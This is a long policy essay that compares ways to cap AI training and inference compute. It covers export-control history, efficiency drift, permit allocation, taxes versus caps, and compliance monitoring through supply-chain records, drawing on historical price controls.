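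Slower connections matter when thousands of chips train one model, but engineers can partly make up for them with better software. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s for roughly eight weeks, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that the run used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times their proposed limit, and describe the model as close to the state of the art in August 2025.

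The Commerce Department rewrote the rule on 17 October 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed, so a processing score of 4,800 alone was now enough to require a licence. The H800 scored nearly 16,000. Officials also added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area, so that companies couldn't replace one forbidden chip with several small ones.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the threshold of 2,400 for a chip of its density. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's processing speed, but it read data from its memory faster, at 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. Memory speed often matters more than processing speed when a model generates text, so the H20 was much better at inference than would be expected from its score. The government began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed a few months later to grant them.

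The 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia could choose which one to stay under, and it gave up the feature its customers would miss less. A rule that applies when a product exceeds either threshold is harder to design around. Scher and colleagues draft their cluster rule this way, so that either speed or memory can trigger it. But the H20 shows that even a better rule gives companies a reason to improve whatever features it doesn't limit.

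Arms control has produced the same behaviour. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have. The treaty also restricted cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, and the major navies soon built cruisers up to both limits.

### Speed in operation

Aguirre's other example is a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for running an AI, which is about what 100,000 H100s deliver at half their rated speed. Under the revoked executive order, 10^20 operations per second was the threshold above which computing clusters had to be reported, and a bill in the previous U.S. Congress used the same number to define which data centres it covered. Both thresholds applied to a site's maximum capacity, whereas Aguirre would limit the computing power a system actually uses.

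A limit on how fast a system runs directly addresses a risk Aguirre warns of, that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people, who would then have little chance to notice a mistake and step in. The limit does little about a slow system that gives good advice on making a weapon. At Aguirre's limit, a system using 10^15 FLOP per answer could still produce 100,000 answers every second.

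*Keep the Future Human* describes how chips themselves might enforce such limits. An authority could license a certain amount of training or inference, after which the user would need new permission. The authority could switch a model off by withholding that permission. If each license covered only a small amount, the user would need to renew it almost continuously.

If a cap limits a system's speed, its owner can still get the same work done by waiting longer. Companies could also run several systems, each below the limit, so a legislator would have to decide whether a thousand AI agents working on one project count as one system or a thousand. If they count separately, the limit hardly affects a large team of agents. If all of a company's agents count together, a popular chatbot could exceed the limit just because it has many customers.

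Scher and colleagues leave inference out of their limits because controlling it would need more invasive inspection. They hope to stop training before anyone builds a model that is dangerous to run. But they accept that governments would have to control inference too if a model could already cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI development.

The second condition may be close. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that is right, a limit on training alone is harder to defend now than when Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in November 2025, because a company could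 use the models it already has to find better methods without starting a forbidden training run.

### Access to a capability

A legislator can also restrict who may use a dangerous capability, without limiting training or chips. The restriction then applies to individual people or requests. This targets the harm closely when the danger is misuse by outsiders, because most customers of a powerful model never ask for anything harmful.

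Developers already limit some access themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because it could not rule out that the model would give serious help. OpenAI has made some business customers verify their identity before using certain advanced models. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive use.

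These limits are voluntary, and a developer can loosen them when a competitor releases something similar. They apply to customers but not to the developer's own staff, so they don't reduce the danger that a company will use its best model to speed up its own AI research. A customer who is refused may be able to use another company's model or an open-weight one, or buy access from someone who has it.

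Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference, and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial use. But that finding applies only when the company cooperates and its users have low or moderate skill. None of the methods is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, although controls on the provider's platform may remain in place.

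Checking access also intrudes on more people. A regulator examining a training run deals with one developer, while someone checking requests may have to read what millions of people ask. Ansari notes that identity checks were designed for large customers who rent many chips long-term, and that they are harder to apply to huge numbers of small automated requests.

### Whether to count compute or test capability

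The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines its 10^25 pause with a permanent ban based on capability. Stan describes the bill as banning any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only matched people in most tasks would be illegal under the summary's wording but might be legal under the bill.

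Under either version, someone must still decide which tasks count and which humans to compare the model with. A model might beat the average adult at most tasks but the best specialist at few of them. The Edict had the same fault in its grades of wine, which it left undefined.

The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Two of these are the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Reason objects that this would ban models already in use, because the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to do both.

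The objection is right about the text. Sanders and Casar might reply that they want to stop work on such models, but a pause on development is different from a ban on possession. A legislator who wanted to freeze capability at its present level would need to define a threshold above today's models and include a test to show that they fall below it.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Compute is also practical to cap because chips are physical objects, which an official can count without having to agree with the developer about what intelligence is. Chips are expensive, a few companies make them, and a leading developer needs thousands.

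Critics reply that measuring training compute exactly is of limited use if it is a poor guide to risk. Ansari cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between the two is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Any fixed limit also becomes weaker as algorithms grow more efficient. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are useful for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, but can't control what happens after training. A rough measure is good enough for deciding who must undergo testing, since a mistake means some paperwork for a harmless developer, but the same mistake is more serious under a ban because it stops the developer from training its model.

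Supporters of capability tests point out that a test measures the dangerous capability itself, however the developer achieved it. A distilled model that can help make a weapon fails the test just as a huge one does. But the result depends on how much inference the testers allow. A model that solves one problem in a hundred on a single attempt can solve most of them if it has a hundred attempts at each and a way to recognise success. Testers must set a limit on inference, and a determined user may use more. Testers can also miss a capability that better tools would bring out, so failing to find a danger is weaker evidence than finding one.

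Timing is the other difficulty. Suppose a company expects to spend $500 million training a model and then earn $2 billion from it, ignoring other costs. If a regulator forbids the run in advance, the company loses an expected profit of $1.5 billion. If the model fails a test after training, the $500 million has already been spent and the company loses the whole $2 billion by obeying, so it gains a third more from breaking the law than it would have before the run. By then the model also exists, and someone could steal or leak it.

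Testing during training reduces both problems. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could ask for copies of a partly trained model and order a pause if they saw worrying capabilities. A developer stopped a tenth of the way through would have spent much less, and the unfinished model would probably be less dangerous to lose. The draft applies this only to approved runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so officials would still need to count compute to know which models to test.

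## Setting the limit, revising it and sharing out what becomes scarce

The level of the cap determines how much people can gain by breaking it, whatever unit the legislator chooses. In the worked market, the evasion gap at a cap of Q units is the demand price of 100 − Q minus the supply price of 20 + Q, or 80 − 2Q. A cap of 30 units leaves a gap of 20, a cap of 20 leaves 40, and a cap of 10 leaves 60. If a country's inspectors and penalties can deter evasion when the gain is 40 but not when it is 60, the country cannot enforce a cap of 10.

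Proposed limits on AI training differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and only four of them set a strict limit.

Even a well-chosen limit goes out of date. The Edict's maximums became tighter as the coins lost value. A fixed limit on FLOP also tightens as demand for compute grows, but better algorithms let developers build more capable models within it.

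### Rising demand

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. A developer whose largest training run just fitted under the cap when the law began would want a run 125 times as large three years later if its plans kept growing at that rate.

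If buyers in the market in the worked example come to value every unit 40 more, the gap at a cap of 20 doubles from 40 to 80, and penalties that deterred nearly everyone in the first year may then deter few people.

Better algorithms can narrow or widen the gap. A company that only wants a translation tool needs less compute as methods improve, so it has less reason to cheat, but a company competing to build the best model gets more from each unit of compute and will pay more for it.

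Plan A, the scenario in which states auction permits for robots and compute, eases the pressure by letting the cap rise. *Plan A by AI 2040* puts the limit at fourfold growth a year, which gives the United States 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Permits are still expensive because demand grows faster than the cap. A rising cap also increases the amount of compute that someone could divert to a dangerous project.

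### What a fixed limit lets through

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so a developer needs a third as much compute each year to train an equally capable model. After three years the developer needs 1/27 as much, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP allows a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP when the law began. To hold capability to the original limit, the legislator would have to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

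The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models released up to 2023. More recent estimates vary widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four earlier estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, forecasts 20-fold over the following year.

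| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | What a 10^26 cap admits after three years | Cap that would keep out the original capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Assumed above | 3-fold | | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 10^29 | 10^23 |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 8 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

At MIRI's rate, the legislator would have to cut the cap within three years to the amount of computation that sixteen H100s could perform in about nine days. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.7 million in three years, and many more organisations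 could then afford it.

The estimates measure different things. Tadepalli asks how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, and so gives half the weight to an estimate of inference efficiency. Epoch AI and MIRI estimate gains in training, which is closer to what a training cap needs, but their evidence is thin. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain each month compounds to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made more careful comparisons of this kind and still found gains from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

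Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers, may partly explain the high estimates. It allows developers to reproduce an existing capability with much less compute, but as Epoch AI points out, it doesn't help anyone reach a capability that no model has yet had. If a cap stopped everyone from training larger models, there would be no better model to learn from. The high estimates may therefore indicate fairly well how far a legislator must lower a cap to stop more developers from reproducing an existing capability, but they may overstate how fast the best models would improve under an effective cap.

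A cap might also slow the drift by stopping developers from scaling up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces a gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade. Replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7-fold. Both changes help more in larger training runs. Improvements that help equally at every size contributed only 2.6-fold, which Tadepalli converts to about 9 percent a year. If only these continued, there would be very little drift. After three years, a cap of 10^26 would allow what once took 1.3 × 10^26.

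That would greatly strengthen the case for a fixed cap, but it is too optimistic to rely on. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and their results were extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times larger. The experiments also left out gains from later stages of training and did not test the effect of better data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the recent progress.

Researchers also disagree about whether a cap would slow the search for new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithms improve more slowly when less compute is available for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) looked at past innovations and counted how many their inventors could have developed under various caps. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. But the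 compute used to develop new innovations has been growing. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP, and a cap near that level might slow research.

Scarcity can also encourage efficiency. *AI Cap-and-Trade* argues that American export rules gave Chinese developers a strong reason to save compute, and that this partly explains DeepSeek's cheaper designs. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does restrict some research, and it sets its training limit low partly to leave a buffer for progress that happens despite the ban.

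### Rules for changing the limit

The simplest rule is a fixed schedule, like the steps of the Montreal Protocol. A law could cut the training limit each year to a third of the previous year's level. Companies could plan for the cuts, and politicians wouldn't have to vote on each one. But if efficiency rose tenfold a year instead of threefold, after three years the cap would allow 37 times as much effective compute as intended (1,000 ÷ 27). If efficiency only doubled each year, the cap would by then be 3.4 times as strict as necessary (27 ÷ 8).

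A formula could replace the guess with a measured rate. But governments might suspend the formula when they dislike the result, as they did with the oil cap's formula. A more basic problem for an AI formula is that nobody can measure its main input, efficiency progress, well. Tadepalli finds that estimates of it differ by an order of magnitude. The companies with the best data would also have a reason to hide their improvements, since each one they revealed would lower their own limit.

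Some formulas adjust in the wrong direction. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a risk measure that adjusts a model's training compute for its autonomy and reach. It scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system seen so far, so the measure keeps up with the industry. This is useful for deciding which systems deserve the most attention, but it would be a dangerous basis for a cap, because a system's score would fall when a competitor released something more autonomous, even though the system was no safer.

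An expert body can weigh evidence that a formula would leave out, such as a new training method or a worrying test result. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would monitor medium-sized training runs partly to keep up with improvements in algorithms. But experts need time to agree, and companies and governments would lobby them. If rival states had to approve every change, any one of them could block a cut to the limit.

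The law could also include a trigger. Plan A leaves consumer chips outside its main limits because nobody could gather enough of them in secret. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan suggests tradable permits or redesigned chips if consumer hardware production seems likely to reach about twice its current level. Such a trigger works best for something officials can count, such as chip production.

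An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law that may have become useless or harmful, but it also gives people a reason to wait and prepare. Suppose a five-year ban on larger training runs doesn't restrict chip production or research. If the stock of chips doubles every six months and efficiency triples each year, developers will have about 250,000 times as much effective compute when the ban ends as when it began (1,024 × 243), so the first run afterwards could be an enormous jump.

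Growth in chips weakens a ban even before it expires. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two rival countries, one six months behind the other, while their compute doubles every six months. If the country behind secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have much less time to notice and respond. In the worked example, both countries find the agreement worth its monitoring cost for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much. Gan's figures are illustrative, but they are a good reason to limit the growth of chip stocks as well as the size of training runs.

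Since the rate of efficiency growth is so uncertain, a sensible rule would combine a schedule with an expert body. The limit would fall automatically each year, and the experts could change the size of the cut within set bounds. If they could not agree, the scheduled cut would go ahead. This would sometimes make the cap too strict, but if the experts had to agree before every cut, an obsolete limit could stay in place for years.

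### The rush before the law begins

A ban announced in advance gives people a reason to do the forbidden thing early. With a year's notice, an owner of 100,000 H100s running at half their rated speed could finish about 30 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, or one run of 3 × 10^27. The models would still exist after the ban took effect. Scher and colleagues' limit on further training of existing models would stop owners from improving them much, but not from using them.

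Barnett warns that governments may stockpile too, buying chips before an expected global prohibition to keep some unmonitored capacity. Sales records would help to find these stocks, but smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Barnett thinks it is much easier to track new chips as they leave the few factories that make them than to find chips already sold. Governments could therefore start recording production well before they agree on a cap, and doing so would commit them to very little.

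A law can worsen the rush if it bases each company's future allowance on its compute use in the year before the law begins, because a company that doubles its use that year doubles its allowance. The OPA avoided a similar problem in April 1942 by basing its ceilings on March prices, which sellers could no longer change. An AI law could likewise use a baseline from before anyone proposed the scheme. Companies founded since then would need allowances from a separate reserve.

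### Who gets the compute

Allocating training runs first come, first served would recreate the race among Alaskan crab boats. If the law allowed ten large training runs a year, each developer would try to start before the others, which would leave less time for safety work.

Sharing by past use avoids the race. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes a version known as grandfathering, in which a company that used 1,000 units in the baseline period might get 900 now and fewer each year. This is simple, and established companies are likely to accept it because they receive nearly all of the scarce compute free, but newcomers receive none.

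*AI Cap-and-Trade* recommends benchmarking for its own scheme, which limits the power used for inference. A company's allowance depends on how much computing it does and on a standard for energy use. If the standard is one unit of energy per unit of computing, a company that does 100 units of computing receives permits for 100 units of energy. If it needs only 0.8 units of energy per unit of computing, it can sell permits for 20 units, or use them all and do 125 units of computing. This makes sense for saving electricity, but it would be perverse as a safety measure because the most efficient developers could do the most computing.

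A useful result of the scheme's mathematics is that a company's free allocation of permits affects its wealth but not how much it computes. A company gets diminishing returns from computing and pays a cost *a* for each unit. In a simple case its best amount is the square root of 1/*a*, so at a cost of 0.01 it uses 10 units. If permits trade at a price of 0.03, each unit costs it 0.04 in total and it uses 5. It uses 5 whether the government gave it 8 permits or 2, because using a permit means giving up the chance to sell it.

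But the model covers only one year. If computing more this year gives a company a larger allowance later, as benchmarking implies, the company has a reason to use more than 5. The model also takes the permit price as given, whereas under a real cap the price would depend on how many permits the government issued.

Officials could instead issue licences to the developers they consider safest. This is the only method in which officials directly judge whether a company should have the compute at all, but it also gives them a valuable favour to hand out. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a compromise in which companies buy tradable permits for high-stakes training, and independent evaluators set a multiplier that determines how many permits each run needs. A developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would need permits for only half its compute.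 This would reward safety work if the evaluators could measure it. However, the permits would no longer fix the total amount of compute, since they would cover twice as much training if every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5.

When the government auctions permits, it collects the evasion gap as revenue. *Plan A by AI 2040* describes a US cap of 80 million robots in 2032, with permits at around $200,000 each. If the government sold 80 million permits at that price in one year, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American. That is close to the $45,000 citizen's dividend paid that year in the scenario. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares the arrangement to a tax on capital that funds a basic income. The public shares the proceeds, but a small group still owns the machines.

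Auctions tend to favor less careful bidders, which matters more for AI than for taxis. A developer that ignores a risk of catastrophe will value a large training run more highly than an equally skilled developer that takes the risk seriously, so it will tend to outbid its more careful rival. Developers therefore need to pass a safety test before they can bid in an auction for dangerous training.

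| Method | Who gets the compute | Who keeps the gap |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The fastest buyers | Those buyers, less the cost of racing |
| Past use | The largest existing users | The same companies |
| Licences | Companies that officials choose | Licence holders |
| Auction | The highest bidders | The government |
| Free tradable permits | The highest bidders, after trading | Whoever received the permits |
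| Tax instead of a cap | Anyone willing to pay the tax | The government |

Countries would argue over shares as well. *Plan A by AI 2040* says there is no natural way to divide a robot cap between the United States and China. China would lose out under an equal limit per person, and the United States would object to shares based on how many robots each country already has. For compute, the positions would probably be reversed, since American companies own most of the world's AI chips and China has about four times as many people.

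### A tax instead of a cap

Support for a tax on compute has grown quickly. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) opposes the tax but quotes the economist Anton Korinek as saying the idea has become much more mainstream. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that governments could introduce such taxes quickly because they already have tax offices and accountants and would not need to settle disputed definitions of AI.

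Weitzman's 1974 result helps show when a tax is better than a cap. In the worked market, suppose every unit harms other people by 40, however many units people use. The right quantity is then 20, where the gap between the demand and supply prices is also 40. The government can reach that quantity with a cap of 20 units or a tax of 40 a unit.

Now suppose buyers value each unit at 20 more than officials expected. Under the cap, people still use 20 units. Under the tax they use 30, because the thirtieth unit is worth 40 more to its buyer than it costs to supply. Each unit still does 40 of harm, so 30 is now the right number. The cap blocks ten units that would have done more good than harm, for a total loss of 100.

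The result changes if harm rises steeply. Suppose the twentieth unit does 40 of harm and each further unit does 10 more than the one before. With the higher demand, the right quantity is 21.7 units. The cap of 20 is slightly too strict and loses about 17. The tax again lets people use 30 units, which loses about 417. A mistake in the tax rate causes a large loss here because the extra units are so harmful.

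In *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (1976), Roberts and Spence proposed a mixed system in which the government issues tradable permits, charges a fee to anyone who exceeds them and pays a subsidy for permits that go unused. The fee acts as a ceiling on the permit price and the subsidy as a floor (Oxera, *Analysis of the Interactions and Combinations of Tax and Permit Trading Instruments*, 2003). In the worked example, the government could issue 20 permits, sell extra ones at 50 and buy back spare ones at 30. With the higher demand, people would buy five extra permits and use 25 units.

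| Loss when demand is higher than expected | Cap of 20 | Tax of 40 | 20 permits, with extra ones at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit does the same harm | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Harm rises steeply | 17 | 417 | 67 |

The mixture also limits the reward for cheating, because nobody would pay more than 50 for an illegal unit if the government sold legal ones at that price. When demand rises, the gain from evasion grows from 40 to 60 under the plain cap and stays at 40 under the tax. The mixture helps a government that doubts it can enforce a strict cap, but it does so by allowing more of the activity.

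For harms that build up gradually with total use, such as the strain that data centres put on electricity supplies, a tax or a mixture seems suitable, but the tax would have to be large enough to matter. *AI Cap-and-Trade* cites a proposal to tax data centres' electricity at 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 chip draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, so the tax on running one non-stop for five years would be about $1,600. That would add little to the chip's $30,000 cost and would hardly affect companies that increase their spending fourfold a year.

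The tax base also matters. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour a surcharge on AI model use at the point of sale. Taxing paying customers suits their aim of protecting public revenue, but a developer that used its best model only for its own research would make no sale and so pay no surcharge.

Weitzman's rule favours a cap for catastrophic risks from very large training runs. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, showed that the rule can still hold when several jurisdictions affect one another, so each should compare its own costs and benefits. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a corrective tax on AI is not enough when people disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what developers expect. They recommend that the regulator decide whether each system needs controlled testing before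 release, then use the results to allow or forbid that release.

### Why one large run is different

Tradable permits fix the total amount of compute but let people decide where to use it. That is harmless if only the total matters. But suppose a hundred companies each hold a permit for 10^25 FLOP of training, and a single run of 10^27 FLOP could produce a dangerous system. One company could buy every permit and legally make that run, while the total stayed exactly what the legislator intended.

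*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, a paper on a similar problem in the economics of pollution, finds that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. A hundred small training runs are a poor substitute for one large run if a company wants the best model, and they don't raise the same fears among the public.

A law could therefore combine a tradable limit on total compute with a limit on each run that nobody can pay to exceed. Selling extra permits, as in the Roberts and Spence mixture, is likewise reasonable for total compute, but a government that believes a run above 10^27 could be catastrophic should not sell permission for one at any price.

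Saving permits also needs a limit. *AI Cap-and-Trade* would let companies keep unused allowances for future years, as many pollution schemes do. If efficiency triples each year, a permit for 10^25 FLOP will after three years be enough to reach a capability that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP when the government issued the permit. Companies could legally stockpile permits, and the longer they waited, the more capability each permit would allow. A safety law should make permits expire, or reduce their face value each year along with the cap.

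### Exempting the state

Governments will want exemptions for their own work, as the Roman state apparently did for its cargoes. Barnett expects some states to refuse to include chips in sensitive military data centres. If a cap is meant to save electricity, exempting the armed forces reduces the savings only by the amount they use. But the exemption may defeat the purpose of a cap meant to prevent anyone from building a system that nobody can control, because a military laboratory could lose control of a system just as a company could.

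An exemption also makes other countries less willing to comply, because they can't tell whether a closed military site contains a small permitted project or a large forbidden one. Barnett notes that this is a problem even if no secret project exists. Each side would then have a reason to keep some exempt capacity of its own.

A military exemption is harder to contain when contractors are involved. Governments buy much of their advanced technology from private companies, and the developers with the largest data centres would be obvious suppliers. If the law exempted any company with a defence contract, the contract would become a valuable permit to exceed the cap. A company could train a model for the military and then use the model, or what it had learned from training it, in its commercial products, which would lead its competitors to demand contracts too.

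A narrower exemption would apply to a named project in a separate facility and expire when the project ended. The government could also count the project's compute against the national total and buy permits for it at auction like everyone else. Outsiders would then know how much compute the state used, even if they didn't know what for, and officials would have to take that compute away from someone else. None of this would make a forbidden training run safe, so the limit on the size of a single run should apply to the state as well.

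## Measuring compliance without relying on the regulated party's word

Enforcing a cap on compute, against a company or an army, requires some way to find out how much compute it uses. Roman officials had the same difficulty with prices, because the Edict set about 1,400 ceilings but gave them no method of checking compliance. But within a few years of its lapse, officials in Egypt were collecting regular price reports, and they kept doing so for generations.

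### The monthly declarations at Oxyrhynchus

From at least 310 until at least 359, trade guilds in the Egyptian city of Oxyrhynchus declared their prices under oath to a local official, the *logistes*, at the end of every month. In Attalus' *Sworn Declarations by Guilds of Workmen*, the coppersmiths of 338 declare a price of 10,000 denarii for a pound of malleable copper and 6,000 for a pound of cast copper. The Edict's ceiling for a pound of unworked bronze, which is mostly copper, had been 50 denarii.

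Inflation on that scale would have made any fixed list of maximums useless, but a monthly report only needed a new number.

Most guilds declared what they paid for materials, not what they charged for finished goods. Fikhman lists bakers who reported the price of wheat, beer-sellers who reported barley and potters who reported pitch. An official who knew the price of barley could judge whether it justified a beer-seller's price increase. If barley had risen by a tenth and beer had doubled, the cost of barley would not explain the increase.

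The paperwork was light because clerks in the logistes' office copied the previous month's text and left blanks for the prices, the names of the guild's heads and their signatures. The two beer-sellers who made their guild's declaration in 338 were illiterate, so a man named Theon wrote for them. Early declarations included a phrase stating that the guild was acting on orders. The phrase had disappeared by 326, which Fikhman takes as a sign that the reports had become routine.

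Provincial officials then compiled summaries of eleven staples, including gold, wheat and radish oil, for each four-month period. The surviving summaries date from the fifth century. Fikhman believes officials sent such summaries to Alexandria, and from there to Constantinople.

Collecting price reports is much easier for a government than fixing prices, because officials need to know only what people paid. To set a ceiling, they have to know the right price for every product and place, then stop buyers and sellers who would both gain by ignoring it. Sellers lose no sales by reporting truthfully, so a reporting rule doesn't give them the same incentive to evade.

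Guilds could still gain by lying. In Roman Egypt the state had long based taxes on how profitable each trade was, and it bought goods at prices that took some account of the market. A guild that overstated its costs could hope to pay less tax or get a better price. Its members could also agree on a false figure. In AD 47 the salt merchants of Tebtunis, another Egyptian town, had agreed not to sell below certain prices.

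The oath gave officials someone to hold responsible. In the *Price Declaration of an Association of Salt-dealers* from 312, published in Associations in the Greco-Roman World, the guild's officer declares its prices "at my own risk". Fikhman thinks officials also checked prices from time to time, but nobody knows how accurate the declarations were.

Officials had toured the markets since long before the Edict, and the egg-seller of 327 swore to sell in public so that they could see his prices. He also swore to sell "every day without intermission" (Attalus, *Sworn Declaration by an Egg-Seller*), which kept him from withholding his eggs. The papyrus is damaged where he states what would happen if officials caught him selling at home. The translation on Papyri.info, a database of ancient documents, fills the gap with an editor's guess, the penalty for breaking an oath.

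The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the same approach. It would require owners to move every large cluster of chips into a declared facility, so inspectors would know where to look, and a large cluster anywhere else would be a violation regardless of what it was computing.

### Who holds records of compute

The illegal CFC-11 factories released a telltale gas into the air. Computing does not, but a company that wants a large cluster needs chips, a building and a lot of electricity, and its suppliers keep records of all three.

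| Point of observation | What the records reveal | What they miss | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Which factories could make advanced chips | How many chips they make, and for whom | A few equipment makers |
| Chip fabrication | How many chips exist | Where the chips go | Chip factories and packaging plants |
| Sales | The first buyers | Resale and false buyers | Chip designers, server makers and dealers |
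| Construction and power | Where large data centres are, and their rough capacity | Small sites, and what the machines compute | Satellite firms, planning offices and electricity companies |
| Cloud rental | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Chips that developers own, and rentals from other providers | Cloud companies |
| Training reports | The size and purpose of a run | Runs that nobody reports | Developers |

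The first stages of the supply chain are by far the most concentrated. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all the leading American AI chips, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the fast memory they need. Ownership of the finished chips is more spread out, with thousands of smaller buyers and an unknown number of tenants in addition to the five big American owners. Galbraith's argument that a market with few sellers is easier to control therefore applies best before the chips are sold.

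An equipment maker knows where it delivered each machine, and when its engineers return to service the machine, they can see whether it is still there and in use. Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools in China. ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

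Officials can compare what goes into a chip factory with what comes out. A standard silicon wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, so 10,000 wafers could yield up to 600,000. Some chips are always faulty. If the factory reported 20 percent as faulty when the true figure was 18 percent, 12,000 good chips would go unrecorded. At half their rated speed, these could perform 10^25 FLOP in about ten days. An inspector would therefore need the scrap records and the packaging plant's receipts as well as the factory's total.

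Sales records lose accuracy with each resale. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the policy researcher Tao Burga says that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs American export controls, has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. The authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

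A central chip registry would help verify compliance, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends combining one with location checks. If the buyer and the seller both had to report each transfer by serial number, a missing or mismatched entry would show officials where to start investigating. The registry would still miss transfers that both sides hid, and chips sold before it began would need a separate census.

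### What a power line can reveal

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which its owner has to remove. Epoch AI therefore estimates the size of the largest sites from their cooling equipment. Its analysts identify the equipment in satellite photographs, work out how much heat it can remove and compare the result with building permits and company statements.

How useful this is for a cap depends on where the legislator sets the limit. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that.

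| Training run completed in a month | H100s at half their rated speed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 390 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,900 | 5 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 39,000 | 55 megawatts |

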